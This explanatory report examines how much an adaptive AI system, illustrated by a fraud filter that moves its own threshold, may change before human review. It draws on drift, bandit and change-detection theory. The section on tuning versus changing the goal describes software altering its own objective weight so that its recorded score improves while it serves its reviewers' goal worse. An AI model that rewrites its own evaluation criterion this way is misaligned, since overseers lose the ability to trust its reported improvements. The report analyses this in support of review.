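# How Much an Adaptive AI System Should Be Allowed to Change Its Own Settings Before Review

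## Settings, updates and reviews

An adaptive AI system changes its own behaviour while people are using it, in response to feedback such as clicks, corrections, complaints and measured outcomes. Spam filters, recommendation engines and some medical software do this, and so do assistants built on large language models when they store notes on past conversations and consult them later. With ordinary software, a developer writes each new version and somebody usually checks it before release. An adaptive system makes the change first, and people may review the result a day later, a year later or never. The question is how long review can safely be delayed, and how much the system may change in the meantime.

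In this report, a *setting* is anything the system can change in itself that affects its behaviour, such as a threshold, a model weight (a learned number inside a model), a prompt or a stored memory. An *update* is one change the system makes to one or more settings in response to feedback. The *reviewed version* is the system as it was when it last passed review.

The first definition is broad because a system with frozen weights can still change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) interprets "adaptiveness after deployment" in the EU's AI Act as covering accumulated memory, adjustment from feedback, and what a model learns from the text it is given. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, distinguished updating from learning in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine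 Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. An algorithm may spend weeks learning a new behaviour from new cases, but the update happens only when the new version goes into use.

### A filter that moves its own threshold

Suppose a card payment company uses a model to score each payment between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier fraud, and blocks every payment that scores at or above a threshold. At the last review, the threshold was 0.80. Each night the software raises or lowers it, using the frauds confirmed so far and complaints from customers whose payments were blocked. The scoring model does not change.

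Real systems come close to this. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, modelled their system on the one their industrial partner ran. The partner's classifier usually takes in new data once a day, in the evening, when investigators have returned enough verdicts. It only raises alerts on payments already authorised, while rules that investigators write by hand block payments. The payments company Stripe gives its software more power. According to its *Transaction risk prevention*, Stripe's Radar models score payments from 0 to 99, learn from merchants' fraud reports, and by default block any payment that scores 75 or above.

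The filter immediately has the payment's amount, its score and whether it went through. If staff check a payment by hand, they take from several minutes to a few hours to reach a verdict, according to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018). But staff can check only a small fraction of payments, and most confirmations of fraud arrive much later. In the real system behind *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days. Chargebacks, in which the bank reverses a payment the cardholder disputes, can take longer still, up to a deadline that *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) attributes to the card issuers. If the filter's frauds are confirmed at a similar pace, yesterday's count includes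 only about three frauds in ten. Software that treats that count as complete could easily raise the threshold because fraud appears low.

Once the filter blocks a payment, nobody can observe whether the cardholder would later have disputed it. Manapat described this problem from his work at Stripe in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. A blocked customer's silence does not prove that the block was correct, because an honest customer may use another card instead of complaining. There is a smaller gap in the data on payments the filter allows. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that the system counts a payment as genuine by default after enough days without a dispute, so a fraud that the cardholder overlooks enters the training data as an honest purchase.

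Late labels and missing labels cause different errors. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if the delay is unrelated to both the model's decisions and the true answer, an estimate from the verified cases only lags behind the present. If the model's decisions determine which answers come in, the estimate is biased. Waiting fixes the lag but not the bias. The usual remedy for the bias is to add a little randomness. Manapat proposed adding it to live scoring, and Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments so that it can measure its models.

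Even a random sample describes only the past. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this by imagining two worlds with the same scores and the same labels received to date, where today's automated decisions are all correct in one and all wrong in the other. No rule that uses only the data in hand can distinguish them, so anyone who vouches for the filter today is assuming something about how fast fraud can change. Deng makes that assumption explicit by adding an allowance to the measured error, equal to a declared rate of change multiplied by the average age of the evidence. If the company tolerates fraud in 1% of approved payments, thinks that share could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, and has labels that are ten days old on average, the allowance is 0.5 percentage points, or half of the limit.

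### Reviews, tests and monitoring

Three kinds of check can protect customers from the filter's errors. A *review* is an examination by people with the authority to accept, reverse or forbid changes. An *automatic test* is a check that software runs and an update must pass before it takes effect, without a person deciding. *Monitoring* is continuous measurement of the running system, and it can trigger a review.

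Suppose the software proposes on a Tuesday night to lower the threshold to 0.79. The automatic test replays last month's labelled payments at 0.79 and lets the update through if the result is no worse than before. From Wednesday morning, monitoring tracks the share of payments blocked and the number of complaints. At the end of the month, the head of fraud operations and a colleague check the current threshold, call some of the customers whose payments the filter blocked, and decide whether to keep it, go back to 0.80, or forbid anything under 0.75.

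Even a good test should not replace the review meeting, because it only applies the criterion somebody wrote into it to labelled payments, which include very few of the blocked ones. A filter that turns away too many honest customers can pass the test every night for a year, and running the test more often does not help. Monitoring starts only once the update is live. An alarm on fraud losses would sound a week or more after the losses began, and it would change nothing unless someone with the authority to reverse the update responded. A person who watches the dashboard without that authority is part of the monitoring. Reviewers can question the criterion and gather evidence that the system lacks, but they are slow and expensive, and they cannot meet every night. A company that relied on reviews alone would let a bad Tuesday update run until the end of the month.

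Deng's paper relies on a similar distinction. A fraud score ranks payments by suspicion, but it doesn't show that the evidence is recent and representative enough to let a machine act on that ranking.

### What "how often" runs together

The number of updates, the size of each, and the total distance from the reviewed version are separate measures, but people usually mix them up by asking how often a system may change. Three hypothetical filters, each starting at 0.80 and running for thirty nights, show how loosely these measures can be related.

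| Filter | Number of updates | Size of each | Threshold after 30 nights | Distance from reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates down and up | 30 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Creeps downward | 30 | 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Moves once | 1 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

A rule that counts updates treats the first two filters alike and passes the third, which has the fewest. A rule that caps each update at 0.01 stops the third but lets the second move just as far in small steps. If θ₀ is the reviewed threshold and u₁ to uₙ are the updates, the distance after n nights is |θₙ − θ₀| = |u₁ + … + uₙ|. This distance can be anything from zero to n times the size of the largest update. Limiting both the number and size of updates therefore bounds the distance, but only loosely. For example, thirty updates of up to 0.01 would permit a threshold of 0.50.

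The size of a change to a setting is also only a proxy for how much the system's behaviour changes. Moving a threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 has a large effect if thousands of payments score between the two values and very little if only a dozen do.

### From locked to continuous

The least permissive option is a *locked system*, whose settings cannot change between reviews. FDA's 2019 paper defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input. This test is useful because it exposes systems that only look locked. For example, an assistant with frozen weights can answer the same question differently in March and in June because its file of memories has grown.

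At the other end, the software may update continuously and without restriction. The fraud filter could then retrain its scoring model, add new inputs and set the threshold at any value. A middle option is for reviewers to authorise changes in advance, within limits. They might allow the filter any threshold from 0.75 to 0.85, provided each change passes the automatic test, and require a review before it moves outside that range. For medical devices, FDA has formalised this option in a document called the predetermined change control plan.

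An FDA slide in FDLI's *The Unique Regulatory Legal and Practical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of talks from the Food and Drug Law Institute, showed the range as a single line, with rare updates by humans at the locked end and frequent updates by computers at the other. This combines who makes the updates with how often they happen, although the two can vary separately. Software might change a setting unattended once a year, while an analyst might change one by hand every evening. FDA's later *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asked manufacturers to state whether software or people would implement each change and, separately, how often. It counted a device that changes once a year or less as primarily locked.

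### Tuning and changing the goal

Limits on settings rest on the assumption that the system is still pursuing the goal its reviewers approved. Tuning changes how the system pursues that goal, but other updates change the goal itself, and these are harder to catch because the system's own measurements may improve as a result. Ma and Wu (2026) warn in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* that if software managing other AI agents can revise its goal or how its results are evaluated, an apparent improvement may reflect only the changed criterion. Their design prevents the software from changing either one and lets it adjust only a bounded set of values.

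With the fraud filter the line looks easy to draw. The threshold is a means, and fewer frauds with fewer angry customers is the end. But the end contains a number too. Let F be the frauds that get through in a month and C the complaints from honest customers, and suppose that reviewers told the software to minimise

L = F + wC, with w = 4,

so that one complaint counts as much as four missed frauds. Assume for the arithmetic that all frauds are the same size, that every honest customer who meets a block complains, and that the score p is an accurate probability of fraud. Blocking a payment then prevents p frauds on average and causes 1 − p complaints, which makes it worthwhile when p is greater than w(1 − p), that is, when p is above w/(1 + w). With w = 4 that comes to 0.80, the reviewed threshold.

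Now suppose the software may also adjust w, and lowers it to 3. The best threshold becomes 3/4, or 0.75. Say that over a month the old threshold lets through 100 frauds and draws 20 complaints, while the new one blocks 19 more payments, 15 fraudulent and 4 honest.

| | Frauds missed | Complaints | L with w = 4 | L with w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 180 | 160 |
| Threshold 0.75 | 85 | 24 | 181 | 157 |

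In the software's record, L falls from 180 to 157, an improvement of 13%, but by the reviewers' criterion the filter has become very slightly worse. This can't be determined from the threshold alone, because a move to 0.75 could also have been good tuning. If 18 of those 19 payments had been frauds, the lower threshold would have scored better at w = 4 as well. Scoring the new settings with the old weights distinguishes the two cases.

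Changes to w should go to review, because the software cannot determine whether a change corrects a measurement or sets a new goal. There is a fair argument for treating w as one of the means, since complaints are only a proxy for honest customers turned away. If half of those customers never complain, a weight of 4 per complaint amounts to 2 per customer, and the filter will settle at a threshold of about 0.67, well below what the reviewers intended. Doubling w to 8 would then correct the measurement and restore the balance they chose. But the filter has no record of which blocked payments were honest, so it cannot determine how many honest customers stay silent. Someone has to telephone the customers to find out.

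Deng's framework achieves the same result without using the weight. The organisation sets one limit on fraud among approved payments and another on honest payments among those blocked, and the software searches for thresholds that satisfy both. It cannot exceed one limit to improve the result on the other.

Nannini and colleagues consider a system that modifies "its goals without external intervention, control or oversight" to be science fiction. That may be true of grand goals, but a system needs only write access to w to change a modest one. The check with the old weights also works only where the goal exists as a separate number, which it may not in an assistant that rewrites its own prompt. If such an assistant stores a note that customers dislike refusals, the note could be advice about tone or a new priority, and reviewers would have no separate weights to hold fixed to find out which.

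### How the limits fit together

The fraud filter needs some minimum rate of change because fraudsters change their methods, and a threshold that stays at 0.80 gradually becomes less suited to the payments it screens. The rate also needs a maximum, since evidence arrives late and is noisy, and a filter that changes again before the effect of its last change is visible can end up reacting to its own errors. Small updates add up, as with the filter that gradually moved to 0.65, so the total change needs a limit whatever the rate. Reviews take time that people could spend checking payments, but losses grow while a review is delayed, so the interval between reviews depends on balancing the two.

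The minimum may be higher than the maximum. If fraudsters switch tactics every three days and most labels take a week or more to arrive, nightly updates will not keep up safely. The company would then do better to spend its money on getting evidence faster, such as through more manual checks, than on updating more often.

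## Why forbidding change is also risky: drift in the environment

Locking the fraud filter at 0.80 would remove every risk from unreviewed updates, but it would leave the filter exposed to *environment drift*. This is change over time in the data or conditions a system meets, rather than in the system itself.

### Kinds of drift

Sometimes only the inputs drift, which statisticians call covariate shift. In December the filter may receive more large payments, and more from abroad, than it did in October. If every score is still an accurate probability of fraud, 0.80 remains the right threshold. But if the model learned from very few foreign payments and scores them badly, a larger share of its scores will now be inaccurate.

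The fraud rate can also drift while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before. Suppose fraud doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% of all payments. The odds that a payment with any given score is fraudulent roughly double too. A score of 0.80 used to mean odds of 4 to 1, but now means about 8 to 1, or a probability of 0.89. To keep blocking at a true probability of 0.80, the filter has to block at a score of about 0.67. Moving the threshold is enough to correct the error because the scores still rank payments correctly.

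Adjusting a fraud filter's threshold can't fully correct for a change in the relation between inputs and fraud, known as concept drift. Fraudsters might discover that small grocery purchases go through and start testing stolen cards that way. The model would then score these purchases too low, because similar ones were almost always honest last year. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these frauds but would also flag many honest purchases. The company needs to retrain the scoring model, which the filter can't do.

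These changes can be gradual, like customers moving to online shopping over several years, or sudden, like a leak that puts 50,000 card numbers on sale overnight. Some recur, like the December peak, and may need no updates at all. *Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026), a paper on forecasting models that learn while in use, uses the word "drift" only for variation that the model's inputs don't explain. If the date is one of those inputs, the model can learn to expect the December peak.

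### The argument against locking

The argument is that a fixed system loses accuracy as its environment changes, and that reviews are too slow to keep up, so allowing some unreviewed change does less harm than forbidding it all.

Some environments change much more than others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a widely used model of COVID deaths, built early in the pandemic at the University of Washington, that repeatedly made wrong predictions. Policy was changing both how many people fell ill, which the model was trying to predict, and the testing data that went into it. Soriano and colleagues, however, checked eight real forecasting datasets and found material concept drift in only two, exchange rates and traffic. Card fraud probably drifts quickly, since fraudsters have a reason to change whatever the filter has learned to catch.

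The evidence that fixed systems lose accuracy is more mixed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) cites studies from 2012 and 2017 in noting that locked clinical models can degrade as medical practice and patients change. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot* calls models' failure to keep pace with critical changes "algorithmic inertia" and counts it among the factors in the 2008 financial crisis. Neither gives a rate of decay that a payments company could use.

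Soriano's group measured how much freezing a model hurts its forecasts, using benchmark data rather than a deployed system. They trained a forecasting model on the first 45% of each series and tested it on the last 45%, comparing a frozen copy with one that had a small add-on that changed its weights at every step.

| Data | Error when frozen | Error when updated at every step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
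| Synthetic, gradual drift | 1.945 | 0.517 | −73% |
| Synthetic, switching regimes | 1.912 | 0.562 | −71% |
| Synthetic, recurring seasons | 0.476 | 0.362 | −24% |
| Real, traffic | 0.456 | 0.456 | none |
| Real, exchange rates | 0.761 | 0.766 | +0.7% |

On series built to drift, freezing greatly increased the mean squared error. On the two real datasets with measurable drift, it caused no visible increase, and the updated copy did slightly worse on exchange rates. The synthetic series favour updating, as the paper acknowledges, because their drift is dense and designed to be learnable. A company therefore has to use its own payments to measure how much error freezing adds, perhaps by letting a frozen copy of the filter score every payment without deciding any. Even that comparison would lack labels for the payments that the live filter blocked.

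Slow reviews matter because evidence accumulates while the system stays unchanged. Katz (2026) calls the result "learning debt" and expresses it as a divergence between the deployed model's beliefs and the beliefs it would hold if it updated continuously. A simplified example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the deployed filter treats payments scored near 0.80 as 80% fraudulent. If the latest labels put the figure at 78%, the divergence is about 0.001. If they put it at 60%, the divergence is about 0.105. The second error is ten times as large as the first, but the debt is more than eighty times as large, so a short delay under mild drift does little harm, while a long one can do a lot.

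The conclusion also depends on unreviewed updates doing more good than harm. If a bad update does three times as much harm as a good one does good, more than three in four updates must be good for updating to beat leaving the system unchanged. The harm from a bad update also depends on how soon somebody reverses it. Besides locking the system or letting it adapt, a company can review it more often or send doubtful payments to staff. Feng's design similarly lets the system decline to predict, for a fixed penalty, when no available version is good enough.

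### What a locked version offers a regulator

Regulators have a good reason to prefer locked systems, because the evidence from a review applies to the reviewed version. Tests of a filter set at 0.80 provide little evidence of how it will perform at 0.65. According to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, medical device assessment traditionally relied on getting the same result under the same conditions. The FDA conceded in its 2019 paper that the traditional approach was not designed for software that adapts.

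In Europe, independent organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that the German alliance of these bodies considered AI that keeps learning in the field uncertifiable in principle. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), issued jointly by the European association of notified bodies (Team-NB) and the German alliance (IG-NB), notes that manufacturers have struggled to prove conformity for such devices. It softens the earlier position a little, calling them not "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures to keep the device operating safely within the scope of its validation.

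That exception is important because validation covers both a version of the software and a population of patients. The same questionnaire asks manufacturers to assess the risk of using a device on patients other than those specified, and the risk of training data that do not match the patients it is used on. Locking a device keeps its software the same, but its patient population can still change. After enough drift, a locked device can be as far outside its validated scope as one that has modified itself.

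In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (*Science*, 2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues asked whether a regulator should authorise only the submitted version of an algorithm or one that can learn, which they called the "update problem". They argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive systems misses the central risks, which are concept drift, covariate shift and unstable models, so theirs is not a plea to unlock algorithms. They concluded that regulators should put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into plans written in advance for future changes.

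A locked system needs monitoring too, but an alarm that depends on fraud labels goes off only after losses have begun. A limit written in advance applies from the first night, so advance limits are worth keeping even if nobody can foresee every change the system will need.

Businesses face the same choice, but no regulator makes it for them. In *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues ask when and how often a firm that locks its algorithms should update them. The mathematics of learning by trial gives a partial answer, starting with an environment that doesn't change.

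### Few updates suffice when nothing moves

Suppose the filter must choose a threshold of 0.80 or 0.75 for each payment. Each choice brings a noisy reward, and the average reward of each threshold never changes. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the total shortfall in reward compared with always choosing the better threshold. If the better threshold's average reward is higher by Δ, and the filter picks the worse one N times, the expected regret is Δ times the expected value of N. A policy that may learn after every payment can keep its worst-case regret over T payments to the order of √T.

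In *Batched Bandit Problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) studied how much worse a policy does if it can learn only occasionally. They were motivated by clinical trials, which treat patients in groups. They divided the T rounds into M batches and let the policy use results only from completed batches, so it can adjust to new results at most M − 1 times.

The policy tries both options equally often in the first batch. After each batch, it tests whether one option is clearly ahead. If so, it uses that option for the remaining rounds; otherwise, it keeps trying both. Before the last batch, it picks the option with the higher average, because it will have no later chance to use what it learns. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret grows as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)).

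| Batches | Chances to change course | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | T^0.667 |
| 3 | 2 | T^0.571 |
| 4 | 3 | T^0.533 |
| 5 | 4 | T^0.516 |
| One per round | T − 1 | T^0.500 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few chances to update. Over T rounds, about log₂ log T batches are enough to match the regret growth rate of a policy that learns after every round. That number rises only from 3.2 for ten thousand rounds to 4.4 for a billion. The idea is older than this paper. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) cites a 2013 algorithm that needs only on the order of log log T batches, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extended the result from two options to any number.

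These statements are about growth, so they require caution at ordinary scales. Perchet and colleagues' proof for their policy applies only beyond ten billion rounds, even with just two batches. Their simulations are a better guide. With normally distributed rewards, a gap of 0.1 between the options, and 10,000 to 40,000 rounds, their policy produced less regret with five batches than UCB2, a standard policy, did with roughly fifty. Across all their simulations, UCB2 generally had lower regret, except when rewards were prone to extreme values. But if each batch must wait six months for results, as in a study of sexually transmitted infections that they discuss, their batches would take a year and a half and UCB2's could take 28 years.

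The spacing of the updates matters as much as their number. Splitting T rounds into M equal batches works badly because the first batch lasts T/M rounds even if the answer is obvious much sooner. Perchet's batches instead grow over time. With three batches and a million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the policy would first decide at about round 2,700 and next at about round 139,000. A company that updates its filter on the first of every month is using equal batches. In a stable environment, it would do better to update soon after launch and rarely after that.

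### A budget for drift

In a drifting environment the better option today may be the worse one next month, so a policy that commits for good can lose a little on every later round. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measured how much drift a policy faces with a *variation budget*, V. If μₜ,ₖ is the average reward of option k in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, they require that

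Σ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁,ₖ − μₜ,ₖ| ≤ V, summed over t = 1 to T − 1.

Each round uses an amount of the budget equal to the largest change in any option's average reward since the previous round, and these amounts are added up. An option whose average falls from 0.6 to 0.4 uses 0.2 of the budget, whether the fall takes a year or happens overnight. The budget describes changes in the environment and doesn't limit how much the system itself may change.

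Their policy keeps a weight for each option, raises the weight when the option does well, and occasionally tries options at random. After a fixed number of rounds, it erases all the weights and starts again. Each restart discards some evidence that is still useful, but without restarts the policy would eventually rely on outdated evidence. The best number of rounds between restarts, L, balances these two losses.

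Learning afresh costs regret of about √(L K log K) in each stretch of L rounds. There are T/L stretches, so learning costs T√(K log K / L) altogether. Drift within the stretches adds regret of about V × L, because a change can mislead the policy for up to L rounds before the next restart. A longer stretch reduces the learning cost and increases the drift cost. Setting the two equal gives

L = (K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3),

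which is the length in the paper's theorem, with natural logarithms.

Suppose the filter chooses among K = 10 thresholds over T = 10,000 payments. K log K is then 23.03, and its cube root is 2.845. If the drift V is 10, T/V is 1,000, and (T/V)^(2/3) is 100. Multiplying 2.845 by 100 shows that the policy should restart about every 285 payments, or 35 times in total. If V is 1, the interval is 4.6 times as long, about 1,320 payments, and the policy restarts only seven times.

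The formula determines how long evidence stays useful, not how many updates the policy makes. Between restarts, the policy adjusts its weights after every round. Perchet's result suggests that a few updates might be enough between restarts if the environment barely changes, but neither paper proves that the two ideas combine in this way.

Regret under this policy grows as V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and Besbes and colleagues prove that no policy can achieve slower growth against the worst drift the budget allows. In their simulations with two options and V fixed at 3, regret grew as T^0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. When they let V grow as the square root of T, the exponent rose to 0.92, against a predicted 0.83. If V grows in proportion to T, so does worst-case regret, and even the best possible policy's average regret per step does not shrink to zero.

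The policy also receives each reward immediately, while the fraud filter has to wait for its labels. At 100 payments a day, restarting every 285 payments would discard evidence after about three days, before many fraud labels arrive. At V = 1, restarts would be 13 days apart, so some labels would arrive in time for the filter to use them.

### When nobody knows the budget

The theorem assumes that the policy knows V in advance, but V depends on future events, so in practice it has to be guessed. Guessing too high and guessing too low are not equally harmful. The table shows the two terms above for different guesses, again with ten options and 10,000 rounds and without constant factors.

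| True V | Guessed V | Restart length | Cost of learning | Cost of drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,320 | 1,320 | 1,320 | 2,640 |
| 1 | 10 | 285 | 2,845 | 285 | 3,130 |
| 10 | 10 | 285 | 2,845 | 2,845 | 5,690 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,320 | 1,320 | 13,200 | 14,520 |

Overestimating drift tenfold raises the bound on total loss by less than a fifth. Underestimating it tenfold makes the bound more than two and a half times as large, which puts it above 10,000, the most any policy could lose, so it guarantees nothing. Although these totals are bounds rather than forecasts, a company that can't estimate V should lean towards forgetting early, provided that labels arrive promptly and restarts do little harm. The fraud filter meets neither condition, because its labels arrive late and each restart subjects real customers to poor thresholds.

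V also doesn't measure the shape of the drift. Besbes and colleagues note that if the best option changes only a limited number of times, and the policy can rely on that, other policies achieve regret of order √T. When rewards change smoothly, a policy designed for smooth change consistently did better than the restarting policy in the experiments of *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023). A company may know more about the shape of the drift than about its size. For example, it can reasonably expect shopping habits to change smoothly and fraud to jump when criminals find a new method. Feng concludes that no approval rule fixed in advance suits every level of drift, and has the system learn from monitoring data how readily to accept changes.

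### Frequent or occasional updates

Katz would retrain when evidence supports it rather than on a fixed schedule, and Soriano and colleagues tested a rule of this kind. Their system keeps a running total of its prediction errors, giving older ones less weight, and updates only when the total passes a threshold. Errors from a lasting change keep adding to the total after the effect of a single odd observation would have faded.

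On seven synthetic series built to reward updates, the rule made 52% as many updates as a system that updates at every step, and kept 98.9% of that system's improvement over the frozen model. About half of the every-step system's updates therefore added very little. The rule also updated more often on harder data, making 1.87 times as many updates on the hardest fifth as on the easiest.

The evidence that the extra updates did harm is much weaker. On exchange rates, the rule updated at between 7.5% and 10.4% of steps, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of constant updating at three of the four forecasting distances. At the longest distance, constant updating had a 1.8% higher squared error (p = 0.056) and a 0.6% higher absolute error (p = 0.039). These p-values come from one-sided tests whose direction followed the observed difference. Two-sided tests would roughly double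 both values, and neither result would be significant at the usual 5% level.

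## Telling a real change from noise

Soriano's rule requires errors to persist because a single bad day is weak evidence of a real change. Suppose the fraud filter approves 500 payments a day and 1% of them are fraudulent, or five a day on average. If the rate doubled, the average would be ten. But even at the old rate, chance alone produces ten or more frauds on about 3% of days. A filter that lowered its threshold after every such day would do so about once a month even if the fraud rate never changed.

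The night fraud rises from 1% to 2% is a *change point*, a moment when the process generating the data switches from one regime to another. *Detection delay* is the time, or the number of observations, between the change point and the alarm. Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The usual approach is to fix the average number of observations between false alarms, written γ, and then look for the method with the shortest delay. For the filter, setting γ to one million payments means one false alarm every five and a half years on average, at 500 payments a day.

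### The CUSUM procedure

The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The statistician E. S. Page devised it for industrial inspection, and hospitals now use it to monitor surgery. It compares two explanations of the data, in this case that fraud is still at 1% and that it has risen to 2%.

1. Start a running sum at zero.
2. When a payment's label arrives, add the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of that outcome in the new regime divided by its probability in the old one.
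3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

In symbols, Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(xₜ)/p₀(xₜ)]). With the weights for yes-or-no outcomes in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, each fraud adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, and each honest payment adds ln(0.98/0.99), or −0.0102. One fraud therefore offsets about 68 honest payments. At a fraud rate of 1%, there are 99 honest payments for every fraud, so the sum keeps falling back to zero, but at 2% there are only 49, so it rises. The sum switches from falling to rising at a fraud rate of about 1.44%.

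Without the reset, a year at 1% fraud would take the sum down to about −570. If fraud then doubled, the sum would need about 145,000 payments, or more than nine months, just to get back to zero. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, likewise explains that the sum must never go negative, so that a run of good results does not delay the detection of a later deterioration.

Risk-adjusted CUSUM helps with seasonal peaks by replacing the fixed 1% with the predicted risk of each case. If the alarm is meant to detect a doubling of the odds, a fraudulent payment scored 0.05 adds 0.64 to the CUSUM total, while one scored 0.60 adds only 0.22. A December with more risky payments then raises no alarm as long as the scores remain accurate.

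### How long detection takes

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how short the delay can be. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he developed the first theory that judges a method by its worst-case delay, taking the least favourable change point and the least favourable data before it. As γ grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches

ln γ / D(P₁‖P₀),

and CUSUM achieves it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new regime from the old, the measure that Katz used for learning debt. Here it has a concrete meaning: it is the average amount that one observation from the new regime adds to the running sum, before any reset. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, describes the formula as a budget. The alarm requires ln γ units of evidence, and each observation supplies D of them on average.

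For the filter,

D = 0.02 × 0.693 + 0.98 × (−0.0102) = 0.0039.

This is tiny because 98% of payments are honest even after the change, and an honest payment is almost as likely before the change as after it. The natural logarithm of one million is 13.8, so detection takes 13.8/0.0039, or about 3,500 payments. Over those payments, the filter approves around 70 frauds instead of 35.

The figure is an estimate, and the true minimum is lower. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) shows that a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations between false alarms. This guarantee is very cautious when the evidence is this weak. A threshold of 13.8 guarantees an average of about 1 million payments between false alarms, but would produce one only about every 400 million. A company that trusts its two fraud rates could search for the lowest threshold that still meets its limit, which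 here is about 7.8. The last column below gives the approximate delay with a threshold chosen this way.

| Fraud rises from 1% to | Divergence | Payments until alarm, by Lorden's formula | Extra frauds in that time | Payments until alarm, lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 12,600 | 63 | 5,400 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 3,500 | 35 | 1,800 |
| 3% | 0.013 | 1,050 | 21 | 620 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 330 | 13 | 220 |

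Small changes take far longer to detect and do more damage before the alarm. Fraudsters who raise the fraud rate by half a percentage point get more fraudulent payments through before detection than those who raise it by four points. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) revisits Lorden's formula for an adversary who makes the change smaller as the limit on false alarms becomes stricter. Relaxing the limit helps only a little. If fraud doubles, allowing a hundred times as many false alarms would lead to detection only about 1,200 payments sooner.

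Real detectors can be much slower than the theoretical minimum. Itkin applied the theory to text from language models, where the change point is the first token (word fragment) of an invented claim. With one false alarm allowed per hundred tokens, the formula gave a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the inventions, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the missed ones, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Much of the gap arose because the detector's score captured only about 22% of the evidence in its inputs.

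If the filter updates every night, which means every 500 payments, it will update about seven times before there is enough evidence to detect one doubling of fraud. Even with the lowest possible threshold, it will update three or four times. Most of these updates therefore respond to too little data to distinguish a real change from chance. They also break the calculation's assumption that all data after the change point come from one new regime, because the mix of approved payments changes again each time the filter's threshold moves.

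### Methods that assume less

CUSUM requires a model of the data both before and after a change. A company may know its normal fraud rate fairly well, but it can't know in advance what the rate will change to. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops monitors that require only a description of normal behavior, such as "the average loss is at most 1%".

An e-detector works like a series of bets that conditions are no longer normal. Before each payment, the monitor adds one unit to its stake. It then multiplies the whole stake by a factor that averages at most 1 under normal conditions. For losses between 0 and 1 that normally average at most 0.01, a suitable factor is 1 + λ(x − 0.01), where x is the loss and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 1.01, a complete loss doubles the stake and an honest payment shrinks it by 1%, so the factors match CUSUM's. But here x can also be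 the share of a payment that the company fails to recover, and nobody has to specify how those shares are distributed.

The stake is defined so that, under normal conditions, its average at the time of any alarm is no more than the average number of observations up to then. If the monitor raises the alarm only when the stake reaches γ, it must therefore make at least γ observations on average before a false alarm. This guarantee holds for finite γ and for observations that depend on each other. Shin and colleagues tried the method on the basketball results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, assuming little more than that no game would end with a margin above 80 points. With γ set at 1,000 games, the monitor raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

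Conformal test martingales can detect a change without a description of the normal regime. The monitor gives each new payment a strangeness score and ranks it among all the payments so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the monitor bets that high or low ranks will turn up more often than that. Without a change, a starting stake of 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever growing to 100. This method has two weaknesses for an adaptive system. It detects harmless changes as readily as harmful ones, and payments from the new regime gradually join the comparison group, so an old change looks less and less strange.

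A third approach monitors the harm directly. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks a deployed model's average error since launch. The method computes a lower confidence bound on that average that stays valid however often it is checked. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the model's original error plus a tolerance. It assumes that each loss lies within a known range and that observations are independent, but it assumes nothing about the kind of drift.

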